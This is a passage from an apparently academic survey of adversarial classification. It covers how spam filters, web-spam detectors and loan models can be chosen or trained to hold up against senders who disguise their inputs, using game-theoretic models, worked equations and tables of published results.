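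For $r=6$, the second condition can never hold, because even if all spam were disguised, catching it wouldn't justify flagging 90% of legitimate mail. The first condition fails once $T$ reaches $13/16$. At that point 15% of spam still has the feature, compared with 10% of legitimate mail. Flagging those messages would avoid a loss of $0.8\times0.15=0.12$ from missed spam and add a loss of $6\times0.2\times0.1=0.12$ from false positives. Flagging them therefore doesn't reduce the total loss, and would increase it if any more spam were disguised, so the filter passes everything.

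This pass-all rule also lets through the messages that spammers failed to disguise, so their gain under the experiment's profit function rises from about 1.32 to 1.59 at $T=13/16$. More disguise would only reduce the value of their messages, so $13/16$ is the equilibrium. The filter misses all the spam there, but no other rule based on this feature would do better.

Adding more features of the same kind may not help. Suppose the features are independent, and feature $j$ appears in a fraction $b_j$ of spam and a smaller fraction $g_j$ of legitimate mail. Spammers who remove each feature $j$ with probability $1-g_j/b_j$ make the two classes identical, however many features there are. The filter must then pass all mail if the Bayes threshold $\eta$ is at least 1 and block all mail otherwise. Here $\eta$ is 0.75 for $r=3$ and 1.5 for $r=6$. When $\eta\ge1$, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues expect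 most sets of features to be equally useless after attackers adapt, unless the defender accepts more false positives.

Disguises can prevent this only if they remove most of a message's value to the spammer. With $r=3$, spammers cut back noticeably only when a disguised message was worth about an eighth of the original.

### Choosing features by what is left

The next simulation compares three features, each used alone, with equally common classes and equal losses. Benign values follow $N(1,1)$ for all three features, and attackers again multiply the malicious values by a constant.

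| Feature | Malicious values | Penalty | Initial error | Equilibrium error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $N(3,1)$ | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | $N(3.5,1)$ | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| C | $N(4,1)$ | 0 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Feature C is the most accurate on past data but the least accurate after attackers adapt. Feature A is so hard to fake that attackers barely change it, but it didn't separate the classes well to begin with. Feature B is the best after attackers adapt, so neither initial accuracy nor how hard a feature is to fake is enough to identify the best one.

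Finding the equilibrium for many features at once takes a lot of computation. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues instead find the most profitable transformation of each feature separately and combine the results. In one test, this shortcut gave an error of 0.123, close to the true value of 0.126. In another, it gave 0.034 when the true value was 0.056, so its estimates are rough and can understate the error.

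They used the shortcut to rank all 31 combinations of five Gaussian features, with 30% of inputs malicious. The penalties rose from 0.02 for $X_1$ to 0.10 for $X_5$.

| Features | Initial error | Estimated equilibrium error |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.150 | 0.152 |
| $X_5$ | 0.048 | 0.300 |
| $X_4, X_5$ | 0.023 | 0.297 |
| $X_1, X_2$ | 0.077 | 0.125 |
| $X_1, X_2, X_3$ | 0.059 | 0.107 |
| all five | 0.006 | 0.061 |

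Of the features used alone, $X_5$ has the lowest initial error, but its equilibrium error is no lower than the error from passing everything. Of the ten pairs, the pair $X_4$ and $X_5$ has the second-lowest initial error and the highest error after adaptation.

$X_1$ holds up surprisingly well with the smallest penalty. Its malicious values are widely spread and its benign values are not, so no single multiplier can fit most of the malicious values into the benign range. The malicious values of $X_5$ lie close together, so attackers can move them into the benign range together. $X_1$ has this advantage only if attackers must use the same multiplier for every input. An attacker who could set each value separately would give every input a typical benign value.

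A second simulation used 25 binary features and compared all 2,300 sets of three. The estimated equilibrium error ranged from 0.051 to 0.507. The worst set included a feature present in 99% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail. A classifier using that feature alone would misclassify only 1% of unaltered mail, but the feature was among the easiest to fake.

### Online lending

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also tried the method on loan applications collected in February 2010 from the website of Lending Club, an online lender. Applicants can lie, and the company checked some answers more carefully than others. It relied on credit reports for some information but never verified home ownership.

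The cleaned data had 5,850 applications, split about evenly between good and bad, with 15 features each. The bad class included loans that the lender had written off or that were more than 30 days late. It also included applications that the company had removed, which the researchers altered to look worse by lowering the credit score by three bands, dividing income by three and tripling two measures of debt. The bad class is therefore partly artificial and probably easier to recognise than real bad loans.

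A naive Bayes classifier was 89.95% accurate on this data. When bad applicants could change every feature for free, accuracy after refitting fell to about 61%. The researchers then assumed that five features, including the credit score and the amount of overdue debt, cost $500 to improve by one level, or about 6% of the average loan requested. Accuracy recovered to 72.28%. It was similar at $300, $400 and $600, which suggests that a lender needs to know which features are costly to fake but not the exact price.

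They also ranked the features by how accurate each was on its own after the attack, and kept the top half. Accuracy was 70.92%, only 1.4 percentage points lower. A lender that has to pay to collect or verify information could save a good deal by using only those features.

The lender can also change how much applicants would have to spend to fake a feature. *Adversarial Data Mining*, a later survey of this work by Kantarcioglu and Xi, points out that the defender chooses the features and the type of classifier before the game begins. If the equilibrium error is too high, the defender can make some features harder to fake, pick other features or switch to another learning method. The lender could do the first by asking for proof of home ownership, then rerun the model with the higher penalty to see whether the checks would be worthwhile.

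### When attackers swap one feature for another

So far, we have treated the attacker's penalty for changing each feature separately. But a spammer can often replace one feature with another, such as "money" with "cash", and lose nothing. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) shows that such swaps make it risky to build a filter from a small number of features.

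The usual way to price a disguise is to add up the changes:

$$c(x',x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x'_i-x_i|,$$

where $a_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ to the attacker. Replacing "money" with "cash" counts as two changes, one word removed and one added. Li and Vorobeychik instead give each feature $i$ a class $F_i$ of features that can stand in for it, such as synonyms or misspellings, and use

$$c(x',x)=\sum_i\ \min_{j\in F_i,\;x'_j\ne x_j} a_i\,|x'_j-x_i|.$$

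A term is zero if nothing in the class has changed. It is also zero if the attacker replaces one member with another, because the message keeps its meaning. Deleting "money" without a replacement still makes the term positive. Many disguises that exceed the attacker's budget under the first formula therefore fall within it under the second.

Designers often drop features to avoid overfitting. Suppose "money" and "cash" are both common in spam, but "money" is slightly more informative, so the designer keeps only "money". The filter loses little accuracy on past mail, because many messages that contain one word also contain the other or some other warning sign. But a spammer can now avoid detection by replacing "money" with "cash". If the filter had kept both words, it would still treat "cash" as a warning sign after the swap.

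To measure the effect, Li and Vorobeychik ranked features by how much their frequency differed between the classes and trained filters on the top $n$. A simulated attacker then searched for the disguise that took the least effort, using a limited number of test messages. They tested four types of classifier on three data sets: Enron emails, the Ling-Spam collection and a set of internet advertisements. On the Enron data, $n$ ranged from 5 to 1,000.

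Without an attack, test error on the Enron data was typically lowest with a moderate number of features. Under attack, the best number tended to be higher, and when much of the mail was malicious, evasion could account for most of the error. Swapping made the increase in error larger. In a longer follow-up, *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) found that the increase grew further as they let attackers change two, three or four letters in a word.

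### Two remedies

The first remedy is to merge each class of interchangeable features into one. The filter then checks for any word in the class instead of checking for "money" and "cash" separately, so swapping one for the other doesn't change its input. If the original features were word counts, the merged feature is their sum.

On the Enron data, this simple method often beat two more elaborate defences designed for adversarial settings. It did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam, where an ordinary classifier already had a fairly low error. Merging probably discards useful differences. A deliberate misspelling is a good sign of spam, but a filter that treats "che4p" and "cheap" as the same word can't use it. The defender also has to know in advance which features attackers can interchange.

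The second remedy lets the training method decide how many features to keep. It picks the weights $w$ of a linear filter to minimise

$$\alpha\sum_{\text{benign}}\ell(-w^\top x)+(1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{malicious}}\ell\big(w^\top F(x;w)\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

The function $\ell$ is a training loss, $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two kinds of error, and $F(x;w)$ is the message a spammer would send in response to the filter. The last term penalises large weights and pushes many of them to zero, which removes those features. The method therefore drops a feature only if doing so is worthwhile after spammers respond. The filter moves first in this game, unlike in the game of Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues.

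Li and Vorobeychik turn the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, in which yes-or-no variables record which disguise each spammer picks. The full program would be far too large, so they group the spam messages into about 100 clusters and treat each cluster as one attacker. They also start with a small set of possible disguises. They find the best filter against that set, compute how each attacker would get past it, add those disguises to the set, and repeat until no new disguises appear.

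This method had lower error than the alternatives on all three data sets. When the attacker could send more test messages, the filter used more features. But the method can handle only dozens of features, which is a serious limit because it is meant to fix the problem of having too few. The 2018 paper therefore recommends repeated retraining, which adds new disguises to the training data while keeping all earlier ones. Retraining scales to thousands of features and performs almost as well.

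### Does dropping features help or hurt?

Some researchers disagree that a small set of features is dangerous. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) proposes feature selection as a defence and compares models by how much an attacker must change an input to evade them.

Both views can be right, depending on which features the defender drops. In the model of Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues, the best classifier leaves out weak features, because keeping them would give attackers another way to lower the score. But in the example of "money" and "cash", the word the defender discarded would have revealed the disguise.

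Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, avoid having to settle the question in general. They choose the set of $m$ features that maximises

$$G + \lambda S,$$

where $G$ is accuracy without an attack and $S$ is the average number of changes that a malicious input needs to get through. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the defender will give up for security.

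Equally accurate filters can differ in $S$. Suppose two filters each give a spam message a score of 6 and pass messages that score 2 or below. If the first filter's score comes from two words worth 3 each, the spammer has to disguise both, but if the second's comes from twelve words worth 0.5 each, the spammer has to disguise eight.

The researchers tested the method on a public collection of about 75,000 emails. They selected subsets of various sizes from 500 words, either by accuracy alone or by the combined criterion. They set each filter to flag 1% of legitimate mail and let spammers change up to 20 words per message. Without an attack, the two methods did not differ significantly. Under attack, the combined criterion always caught significantly more spam, whether the spammers knew the filter exactly or had to imitate it using 500 messages of their own. The combined criterion therefore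 added security with almost no loss of accuracy, at least on this data.

### A rule for choosing features

These results suggest judging a feature by its accuracy after attackers have adapted, which depends on how well it separates the classes and how much it costs to fake. In the Gaussian example, the two combine in a simple way. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 in each class, the class means are $D$ apart, and attackers can move it by up to $B$. With equally common classes and equal losses, the lowest risk under attack is

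$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{D-B}{2}\right)\quad\text{for } B\le D.$$

Each unit by which attackers can shift a feature cancels one unit of separation between the classes. A feature that separates the classes by $D=4$ but that attackers can shift by $B=2$ has a risk of 0.159. A feature that separates the classes by only 2.5 but that attackers cannot change has a lower risk, 0.106, even though it makes more than four times as many errors as the first on clean data.

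The defender should use both features if measuring them is free. When they are independent within each class, the best combination has a risk of 0.055. A feature that attackers can partly fake is still useful, as long as the classifier weights it by how well it would still separate the classes after an attack.

Features also have to be judged as a group. How hard it is for an attacker to avoid a word depends on the easiest substitute, and avoiding the word becomes harder if the filter also checks for that substitute.

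### If the costs are uncertain

Defenders rarely know an attacker's cost function, which describes how hard it is to disguise the data. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) prove that even a small mistake about this function can ruin a classifier. For any two cost functions that weight the features differently, they construct data on which each allows a perfect linear classifier, but a classifier that is perfect under one can do no better than a coin toss under the other. They recommend guarding against a range of plausible cost functions.

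Attackers also differ in how easily they can change their features. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) notes that most earlier work assumes either that everyone has the same ability to do this or that the defender knows each person's ability. A defender who doesn't know these abilities can't compute an equilibrium in advance.

The spam filter in the running example is sensitive to such mistakes. Its best rule under attack was to flag every new domain, on the assumption that spammers couldn't get older ones. If a fraction $q$ of the spammers who use new domains can buy older ones, the risk rises from 0.180 to $0.180+0.14q$. Passing all mail has a risk of 0.2, so the defender would do better with no filter if more than a seventh of these spammers can switch.

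But Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's theorem concerns data constructed to make a mistake about attackers' costs as harmful as possible. Choosing between features also often takes less information than predicting the exact risk. In the Gaussian comparison, the feature that can't be faked is better whenever attackers can move the other one by more than 1.5, so the defender doesn't need to know whether they can move it by 2 or by 3. Li and Vorobeychik also found that their retrained classifiers still performed well when the simulated attackers behaved differently from those assumed in training. A defender can repeat the calculation with several plausible costs and check whether the same features are still the best.

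### If attackers don't move first

A second objection is that attackers move first in the game of Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, whereas in practice they usually respond to a classifier that is already running. The game suits a defender who updates faster than the attackers, because, as Zrnic and colleagues argue, updating faster effectively makes the attackers move first.

For a slower defender, the equilibrium error may be too optimistic. If attackers want to maximise the defender's risk $R(T,h)$, then

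$$\max_T\min_h R(T,h)\;\le\;\min_h\max_T R(T,h).$$

The left side is the risk when the defender responds last, and the right side is the risk when attackers do.

In the binary example with $r=3$, spammers at equilibrium remove the feature from 19/32 of the messages that have it. They leave it in the rest only because they expect the filter to be refit. If the filter stayed the same, they would remove the feature from every message and raise the loss from 0.60 to 0.86.

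A defender who had to keep one fixed rule would do best to block all mail, which has a loss of 0.60 whatever the spammers do. That equals the equilibrium loss, so the feature's value in the game is correct even for this defender. But leaving the game's equilibrium filter in place would be worse than blocking all mail.

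## Committing to a classifier that attackers will answer

A defender whose filter will stay in place for months should choose it by anticipating how attackers will respond. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, turn this advice into a training method. The defender moves first by fixing the filter's weights, and senders, who can see the filter, then change their messages to suit themselves best. The defender therefore chooses the weights that will do best after senders have made that change.

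### One optimisation inside another

Let $x_i$ be the features of training message $i$, with $y_i=+1$ if it is malicious and $y_i=-1$ if it is benign. The filter has a vector of weights $w$ and flags a message if its score, $w^\top x$, is positive. Senders want low scores but dislike changing their messages, so message $i$ becomes

$$\hat x_i(w)=\arg\min_{x'}\;\Big[\ell_A(w^\top x')+\frac{\rho_A}{2}\lVert x'-x_i\rVert^2\Big].$$

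Here $\ell_A$ is the senders' loss from a high score, and $\rho_A$ sets how costly changes are. The defender has a training loss $\ell_D$ and a penalty on large weights, and solves

$$\min_w\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_D\big(w^\top\hat x_i(w),\,y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_D}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

To evaluate each candidate $w$, the defender has to solve the senders' problem for every message. Problems with this two-level structure are NP-hard even if everything in them is linear. A small change in $w$ can make the senders' best answer jump. Brückner and Scheffer rule out such jumps by assuming that $\ell_A$ is convex and smooth and that senders can reach any point in the feature space.

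Under those assumptions, a sender's best answer is the point where the derivative of the sender's total cost is zero:

$$\ell_A'(w^\top\hat x_i)\,w+\rho_A(\hat x_i-x_i)=0 .$$

Rearranging gives

$$\hat x_i=x_i+\tau_i w,\qquad \tau_i=-\frac{\ell_A'(w^\top\hat x_i)}{\rho_A}.$$

So every message moves along the weight vector $w$, because moving at right angles to it would increase the sender's penalty without changing the score. The new score is $w^\top x_i+\tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2$, so the defender has to work out only one number, $\tau_i$, for each message, rather than a change to every feature, of which one email collection in the experiments has more than 540,000. The two-level problem becomes a single problem with one equation per message, and standard software can find a local optimum, though not necessarily the best one.

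The assumption that senders can reach any point is unrealistic for email. A word is either in a message or not, but $x_i+\tau_iw$ usually contains fractions of words. The simulated senders therefore have more freedom than real ones.

### Unequal margins

The simplest case is a linear loss, $\ell_A(z)=z$. Its derivative is 1, so $\tau_i=-1/\rho_A$ and every score falls by the same amount, $\kappa=\lVert w\rVert^2/\rho_A$.

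Suppose the defender trains a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that tries to give malicious examples scores of at least 1 and benign examples scores of at most −1. The difference from zero is called the margin. If the scores have to meet these targets after senders respond, then before the response they must satisfy

$$w^\top x_i\ge 1+\kappa\ \ \text{(malicious)},\qquad w^\top x_i\le-(1-\kappa)\ \ \text{(benign)}.$$

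With $\lVert w\rVert^2=1$ and $\rho_A=4$, for example, the margins are 1.25 for malicious messages and 0.75 for benign ones. As the attacker's penalty for changing messages rises, $\kappa$ approaches zero and the method approaches an ordinary SVM. Researchers had already proposed SVMs with uneven margins for other reasons, and the game gives a reason to use them against attackers.

This version assumes, oddly, that legitimate senders lower their scores as much as spammers do. The filters in this model can't add an arbitrary constant to their scores without penalty. If they could, they could cancel a shift that is the same for everyone, and training would give an ordinary SVM again.

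A logistic loss, $\ell_A(z)=\log(1+e^z)$, is more realistic. Its derivative is close to 1 for high scores and close to 0 for low ones, so senders whose messages already pass have little reason to change them. With $\rho_A=4$, the simulated senders added or deleted about 32 words per spam message and 3 per legitimate message. With $\rho_A=256$, they changed about 5 words per spam message and none in legitimate mail.

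### Four email collections

Brückner and Scheffer tested the filters on four email collections, which ranged from 75,000 to 170,000 messages. One came from an email provider (2007 to 2010), one combined public mailing lists with trapped spam (1999 to 2006), and one was the researchers' own mail (2005 to 2010). The fourth was TREC 2007, a public collection covering about three months.

They reserved the oldest 4,000 messages in each collection for training. For each method, they trained 20 filters, each on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from those 4,000. They then split each collection's later mail into 20 blocks by date and measured each filter's F-measure on every block. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged messages that are spam and the share of spam that gets flagged. On each of the 80 blocks, they counted a win for a method if its average F-measure was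 significantly higher than its rival's at the 5% level.

The table shows how the version with the logistic sender loss did against each of the others.

| Rival | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 69 | 6 |
| Logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Stackelberg model with worst-case senders | 48 | 9 |
| SVM trained against worst-case rescaling of features | 30 | 18 |
| Stackelberg model with linear sender loss | 23 | 10 |
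| Nash model | 16 | 14 |

The filter clearly beat the ordinary SVM, but its record against the Nash model was close to even. The Nash model, from *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009), assumes that both sides choose at the same time. The two did not differ significantly in 50 of the 80 blocks. The linear version lost to the Nash model, 17 to 33. So the experiment supports modelling the senders' response, but gives little evidence on whether the defender should assume that senders see the filter first.

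On TREC 2007, most methods performed about equally well. Brückner and Scheffer think this is because the mail changed very little in three months, so game-based filters had little to anticipate. That fits the idea that these filters help by coping with change. But on the provider's mail, their advantage over ordinary methods was largest with small training sets and shrank as the number of training messages grew towards 3,200, so some of the benefit may come from steadier learning on small samples.

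Testing on later mail, like cross-validation, doesn't measure a filter's own risk under attack, because the spammers in these collections had never seen the filters in the experiment. The 80 results also aren't independent, since the same 20 filters produced all of a method's results on a given collection.

### What to assume about the opponent

Commitment is one of three common assumptions about the attacker. The most cautious is that the game is zero-sum, meaning the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. The defender then picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss. This makes sense if attackers want to cause as much harm as possible, or if the defender knows their limits but nothing about their aims. It fits profit-seeking attackers less well, because a spammer's goal of making money isn't the exact opposite of an email provider's goal of catching spam with almost no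 false positives.

In the running spam example, suppose rewording a message costs spammers more than they would earn from getting it through. Then nobody rewords, and flagging suspicious wording has a loss of 0.068 per message. A defender who plans for the worst case assumes spammers will reword anyway, so they flag every new domain and have a loss of 0.180.

The second assumption is that both sides choose without seeing the other's choice, which leads to a Nash equilibrium. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) list the conditions under which this equilibrium is a sensible guide. Both sides must move at the same time, know each other's costs and options, and act in their own interest, and there must be exactly one equilibrium. If there are two equilibria and each side aims for a different one, both can do arbitrarily badly.

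There may also be no stable pair of fixed choices. In the spam example, if rewording takes a little effort, best responses cycle as they do under repeated refitting. The filter alternates between flagging suspicious wording and flagging plainly worded mail from new domains.

Brückner and colleagues avoid this by replacing error counts with smooth, convex losses. At least one equilibrium exists if, in addition, both sides' penalties are strongly convex and their sets of options are convex, closed and bounded. For the equilibrium to be unique, the penalties must also be strong enough to stop either side from overreacting to the other. If both sides have logistic losses and all messages count equally, it is enough that

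$$\rho_D\,\rho_A\ge 1 .$$

There is only one equilibrium under the conditions set by Brückner and colleagues. Let $u$ be a pair of choices (the filter's weights and the changed messages), and let $g(u)$ contain the gradient of each side's cost function with respect to its own choice. They show that $\big(g(u)-g(v)\big)^\top(u-v)>0$ for any two different pairs $u$ and $v$. If both were equilibria, neither side could reduce its cost by moving from one towards the other, so $g(u)^\top(v-u)\ge0$ and $g(v)^\top(u-v)\ge0$. Adding these gives $\big(g(u)-g(v)\big)^\top(u-v)\le0$, which contradicts the first inequality. This argument replaces a proof in the 2009 paper in which Kanzow found an error.

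The condition seems to be stricter than necessary. In experiments for the preprint, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011) started two solvers from different random points. Both reached the same equilibrium even when $\rho_D\rho_A$ was a quarter of the required value. At an eighth or less, some runs reached different equilibria or didn't converge.

They also tested filters against simulated senders who play the Nash equilibrium. On the provider's mail, this attack lowered the F-measure of ordinary logistic regression from 0.957 to 0.912. The Nash version scored 0.924 without the attack and 0.925 with it, which is 0.033 lower than ordinary logistic regression without the attack and 0.013 higher with it. But the simulated senders were responding to the Nash filter, and they could probably have lowered the ordinary filter's score further if they had targeted it.

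The third assumption, commitment, fits attackers who can test messages against the filter before sending them. It doesn't require a Nash equilibrium to be unique, or even to exist. In the spam example, the defender can commit to flagging new domains, which gives spammers no reason to reword their messages.

In the smooth model, a defender who commits first can do at least as well as at a Nash equilibrium, because the defender can always commit to the equilibrium weights, and the senders' only best response to those is their equilibrium one. This guarantee depends on senders seeing the filter and responding as the model predicts. Brückner and colleagues consider full knowledge of the filter a somewhat pessimistic assumption, since email providers and card companies don't publish their defences. If the defender updates faster than attackers do, the attacker-first game from the previous section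 may be a better model.

### How much pessimism costs

In zero-sum training, the result depends heavily on what the defender assumes attackers can do. *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) compares two such assumptions. Under both, attackers can change only malicious inputs, and the SVM minimises its loss against the most harmful change allowed. For fixed weights, finding that change is a linear program, so the training problem can include it and remain convex.

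A free-range attacker can move any feature towards either end of its range. If feature $j$ runs from $x_j^{\min}$ to $x_j^{\max}$, the change $\delta_{ij}$ satisfies

$$C_f\,(x_j^{\min}-x_{ij})\le\delta_{ij}\le C_f\,(x_j^{\max}-x_{ij}),$$

where $C_f$ runs from 0 (no attack) to 1 (complete freedom).

A restrained attacker moves each feature towards its value $x_j^t$ in a typical benign input, and covers at most this fraction of the distance:

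$$C_\xi\left(1-C_\delta\,\frac{|x_j^t-x_{ij}|}{|x_j^t|+|x_{ij}|}\right).$$

The fraction gets smaller as the distance grows, because a larger change is more likely to make the input useless to the attacker. With both constants equal to 1 and a benign value of 1, a feature at 3 can move half the distance, to 2, but a feature at 9 can move only a fifth of the distance, to 7.4.

Preparing for an attacker who can change features freely within their ranges ($C_f=1$) makes a linear detector useless. Such an attacker can give every malicious input the lowest possible score. A linear rule that flags inputs with that score must flag all other inputs too, so the defender can only flag everything or let every attack through.

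Zhou and colleagues tested the methods on 350,000 web pages, some of them spam, each described by 254 features. Their simulated attacker moved each spam page some fraction of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate page. The table gives the accuracy at different fractions.

| Training method | No attack | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 0.874 | 0.769 | 0.644 | 0.534 | 0.427 |
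| Free-range, $C_f=0.1$ | 0.814 | 0.790 | 0.727 | 0.591 | 0.463 |
| Free-range, $C_f=0.9$ | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| Restrained, $C_\xi=0.5$ | 0.855 | 0.833 | 0.772 | 0.641 | 0.454 |
| Restrained, $C_\xi=0.9$ | 0.822 | 0.803 | 0.749 | 0.671 | 0.478 |

The free-range detector with $C_f=0.9$ has the same accuracy whatever the attacker does, as would a detector that gave every page the same label. It is the most accurate of the five only at full attack strength, where spam pages become copies of legitimate ones. Compared with the ordinary SVM, the restrained detector with $C_\xi=0.5$ is about two points less accurate when there is no attack and about 13 points more accurate at an attack strength of 0.5.

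Zhou and colleagues conclude that restrained training does not reduce accuracy on this data when there is no attack. That is roughly true for mild settings, but with $C_\xi=0.9$ accuracy is about five points lower. The test also favours the restrained model somewhat, because the simulated attacker moves spam towards legitimate pages, as does the attacker assumed in restrained training.

Pessimistic assumptions about attacks don't always reduce accuracy this much. On 4,601 emails, the free-range detector with $C_f=0.9$ was 82.4% accurate without an attack, compared with 88.1% for an ordinary SVM. To choose a setting, Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with the attacks that experts consider plausible, then raising the assumed strength until performance is about to deteriorate.

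### Retraining on simulated evasions

The methods described so far need special training algorithms, most of them for linear classifiers. Li and colleagues developed a loop that works with any learning algorithm and any program that simulates an attacker:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. For each original malicious example, compute how the attacker would change it to get past this classifier.
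3. Add every changed version that isn't already in the training data, labelled as malicious.
4. Train again on everything collected so far, and repeat until step 2 produces nothing new.

When the loop stops, the training data contains the attacker's best answer to the final classifier for every malicious example. Let $\bar\beta$ be that classifier's parameters, $L_R$ the final training objective, and $L_A(\beta)$ the objective that counts each malicious example once, as the attacker would rewrite it in response to $\beta$. Then

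$$L_R(\bar\beta)\;\ge\;L_A(\bar\beta)\;\ge\;\min_\beta L_A(\beta).$$

The first inequality holds because losses can't be negative and $L_R$ includes every loss in $L_A(\bar\beta)$, along with losses on the original malicious examples and on older evasions. The second is true by definition. Retraining therefore minimises an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk under attack. The first inequality is perhaps more useful in practice because it bounds the final classifier's own risk.

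The guarantee requires that the simulated attacker find the best evasion, that there be only one best evasion, that the defender keep every evasion, and that the loop end. The loop always ends if the number of possible inputs is finite. The bound applies to the training examples, so a bound for new data must also allow for the usual sampling error.

An upper bound can be far from the optimum. In the Gaussian example, suppose scores come in steps of 0.1, the detector uses a single threshold, and attackers make the smallest change that evades detection, up to a limit of 2. Each round adds copies of malicious examples just below the threshold, and the next round lowers the threshold by one step to catch them. The old copies stay in the data, so the threshold can't jump back up as it did when the defender refitted only to the latest attack. The loop settles after about 18 refits at a threshold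 of about 0.2, whereas the best threshold under attack is 1. The risk under attack is then about 0.23, compared with 0.26 at the original threshold and 0.16 at the best one. The detector ends up too strict because many malicious examples appear in the data several times, which gives misses too much weight.

Li and colleagues point out that fixing this by giving the copies less weight breaks the guarantee. The problem hardly appeared in their experiments. The loop usually ended after 5 to 20 rounds, and the retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than ordinary ones on unaltered data.

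Finding the best evasion is often NP-hard, so Li and colleagues also propose an approximate attacker. It picks a feature at random, makes the change to it that helps most, and repeats until the evasion stops improving. Restarting from several random points makes the attacker less likely to get stuck on a poor evasion. They prove a version of the bound for this attacker, with an extra term that grows with the chance that the attacker misses the best evasion.

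On Enron emails described by 30 features, the loop did nearly as well as the mixed-integer program from the previous section. Li and colleagues then applied it to logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network, using 2,000 features for the emails and 784 for images of handwritten digits. The resulting classifiers stayed accurate under attack, and their accuracy hardly depended on how reluctant the attacker was to alter the data. Ordinary classifiers did much worse against attackers who had little reluctance.

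However, the simulated attackers may be too strong. Li and colleagues also used data from an experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. People were much less successful than the automated attacks. When the researchers trained a filter against a model of these people's behavior, it caught more of the emails that people had rewritten.

### Faster algorithms for squared losses

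Retraining needs no special solver, but it doesn't guarantee the best possible commitment. Since 2020, researchers have found ways to compute that exactly for one special case, in which both sides have squared losses. The defender predicts a number $y_i$, while the data provider wants the prediction to be $z_i$ and pays $\gamma$ times the squared distance that the features move. For a fixed $w$, the provider's best answer changes the prediction to

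$$\frac{w^\top x_i+\alpha z_i}{1+\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

This is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the one the provider wants. The provider has more influence when the model's weights are large or the penalty for changing the data is small. Substituting the formula into the defender's loss removes the inner optimisation, but the remaining problem isn't convex.

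The first method that guaranteed the best solution had to solve about 30 large convex problems in turn. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, showed that solving one is enough, and reduced it to a much simpler type called a second-order cone program. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, solving time fell from about two hours to 0.37 seconds. That is more than 20,000 times faster, or about 9,700 times faster if the 0.41 seconds of preparation is included.

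In 2022, researchers used a change of variables to turn the problem into ordinary least squares with the solution restricted to a sphere of radius 1. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves this version by alternating between two easy steps, solving a system of linear equations and rescaling the result to length 1. The matrix in the equations never changes, so the computer factorises it only once.

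The speedup depends on the data. With 15,000 examples, 30,000 features and about 0.01% of the entries non-zero, the new method took 0.68 seconds, compared with 342 seconds for the 2021 method and 1.35 seconds for an existing iterative solver. With 90,000 examples, the iterative solver was faster, taking 2.8 seconds compared with 9.0 for the new method. When most entries were non-zero, the new method was only about twice as fast as the 2021 method.

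All these algorithms are limited to linear predictors and squared losses, and the tests on real data were of predicting quantities such as wine ratings and insurance costs. For a spam or malware detector, which has to flag or pass each input, retraining on simulated evasions is still the more general option.

### Applicants who respond to a published rule

The same game applies to people who are not criminals, such as wine producers who want better ratings and applicants for loans or university places. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) study it in *Strategic Classification*. A decision-maker publishes a rule, and applicants then change their features if being accepted is worth more to them than the change costs. For one broad class of cost functions, the decision-maker can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule by setting a single threshold on how costly a profile is to reach.

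The main difference from spam is that honest people respond too. In the Gaussian example, suppose the scores measure the risk of lending to each applicant, where the benign class would repay and the malicious class would default. Everyone can lower their score by up to 2 and will do so if it gets them a loan. If the lender lowers the cutoff from 2 to 0, exactly the applicants whose original scores were 2 or below can get a loan, so the error rate stays at 0.0228. If only the defaulters could change their scores, the lowest possible error rate would be 0.1587.

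But about 48% of the applicants who would repay have original scores between 0 and 2, and they now have to spend time or money to get loans they would previously have got without effort.

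## Choosing a classifier when the attacker is uncertain

A defender who commits to a classifier has to predict how attackers will respond to it. The predictions so far have been that either no attacker adapts or all of them adapt as well as their budget allows. Real attackers differ in how much they adapt. Some spammers test every message against a filter before sending it, while others keep sending what they sent last year. The defender may not know how many attackers of each kind there are, what they earn from a message that gets through, or how much they know about the filter.

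### When only some attackers adapt

In the Gaussian example, suppose a share $q$ of malicious inputs comes from senders who adapt and can lower a score by up to 2. The other senders change nothing. A detector that flags scores above $t$ then has the risk

$$R_q(t)=\tfrac12\big[1-\Phi(t)\big]+\tfrac12\big[(1-q)\,\Phi(t-4)+q\,\Phi(t-2)\big].$$

At the best threshold the derivative is zero, so $\varphi(t)=(1-q)\varphi(t-4)+q\varphi(t-2)$. Dividing by $\varphi(t)$ gives

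$$(1-q)\,e^{4t-8}+q\,e^{2t-2}=1.$$

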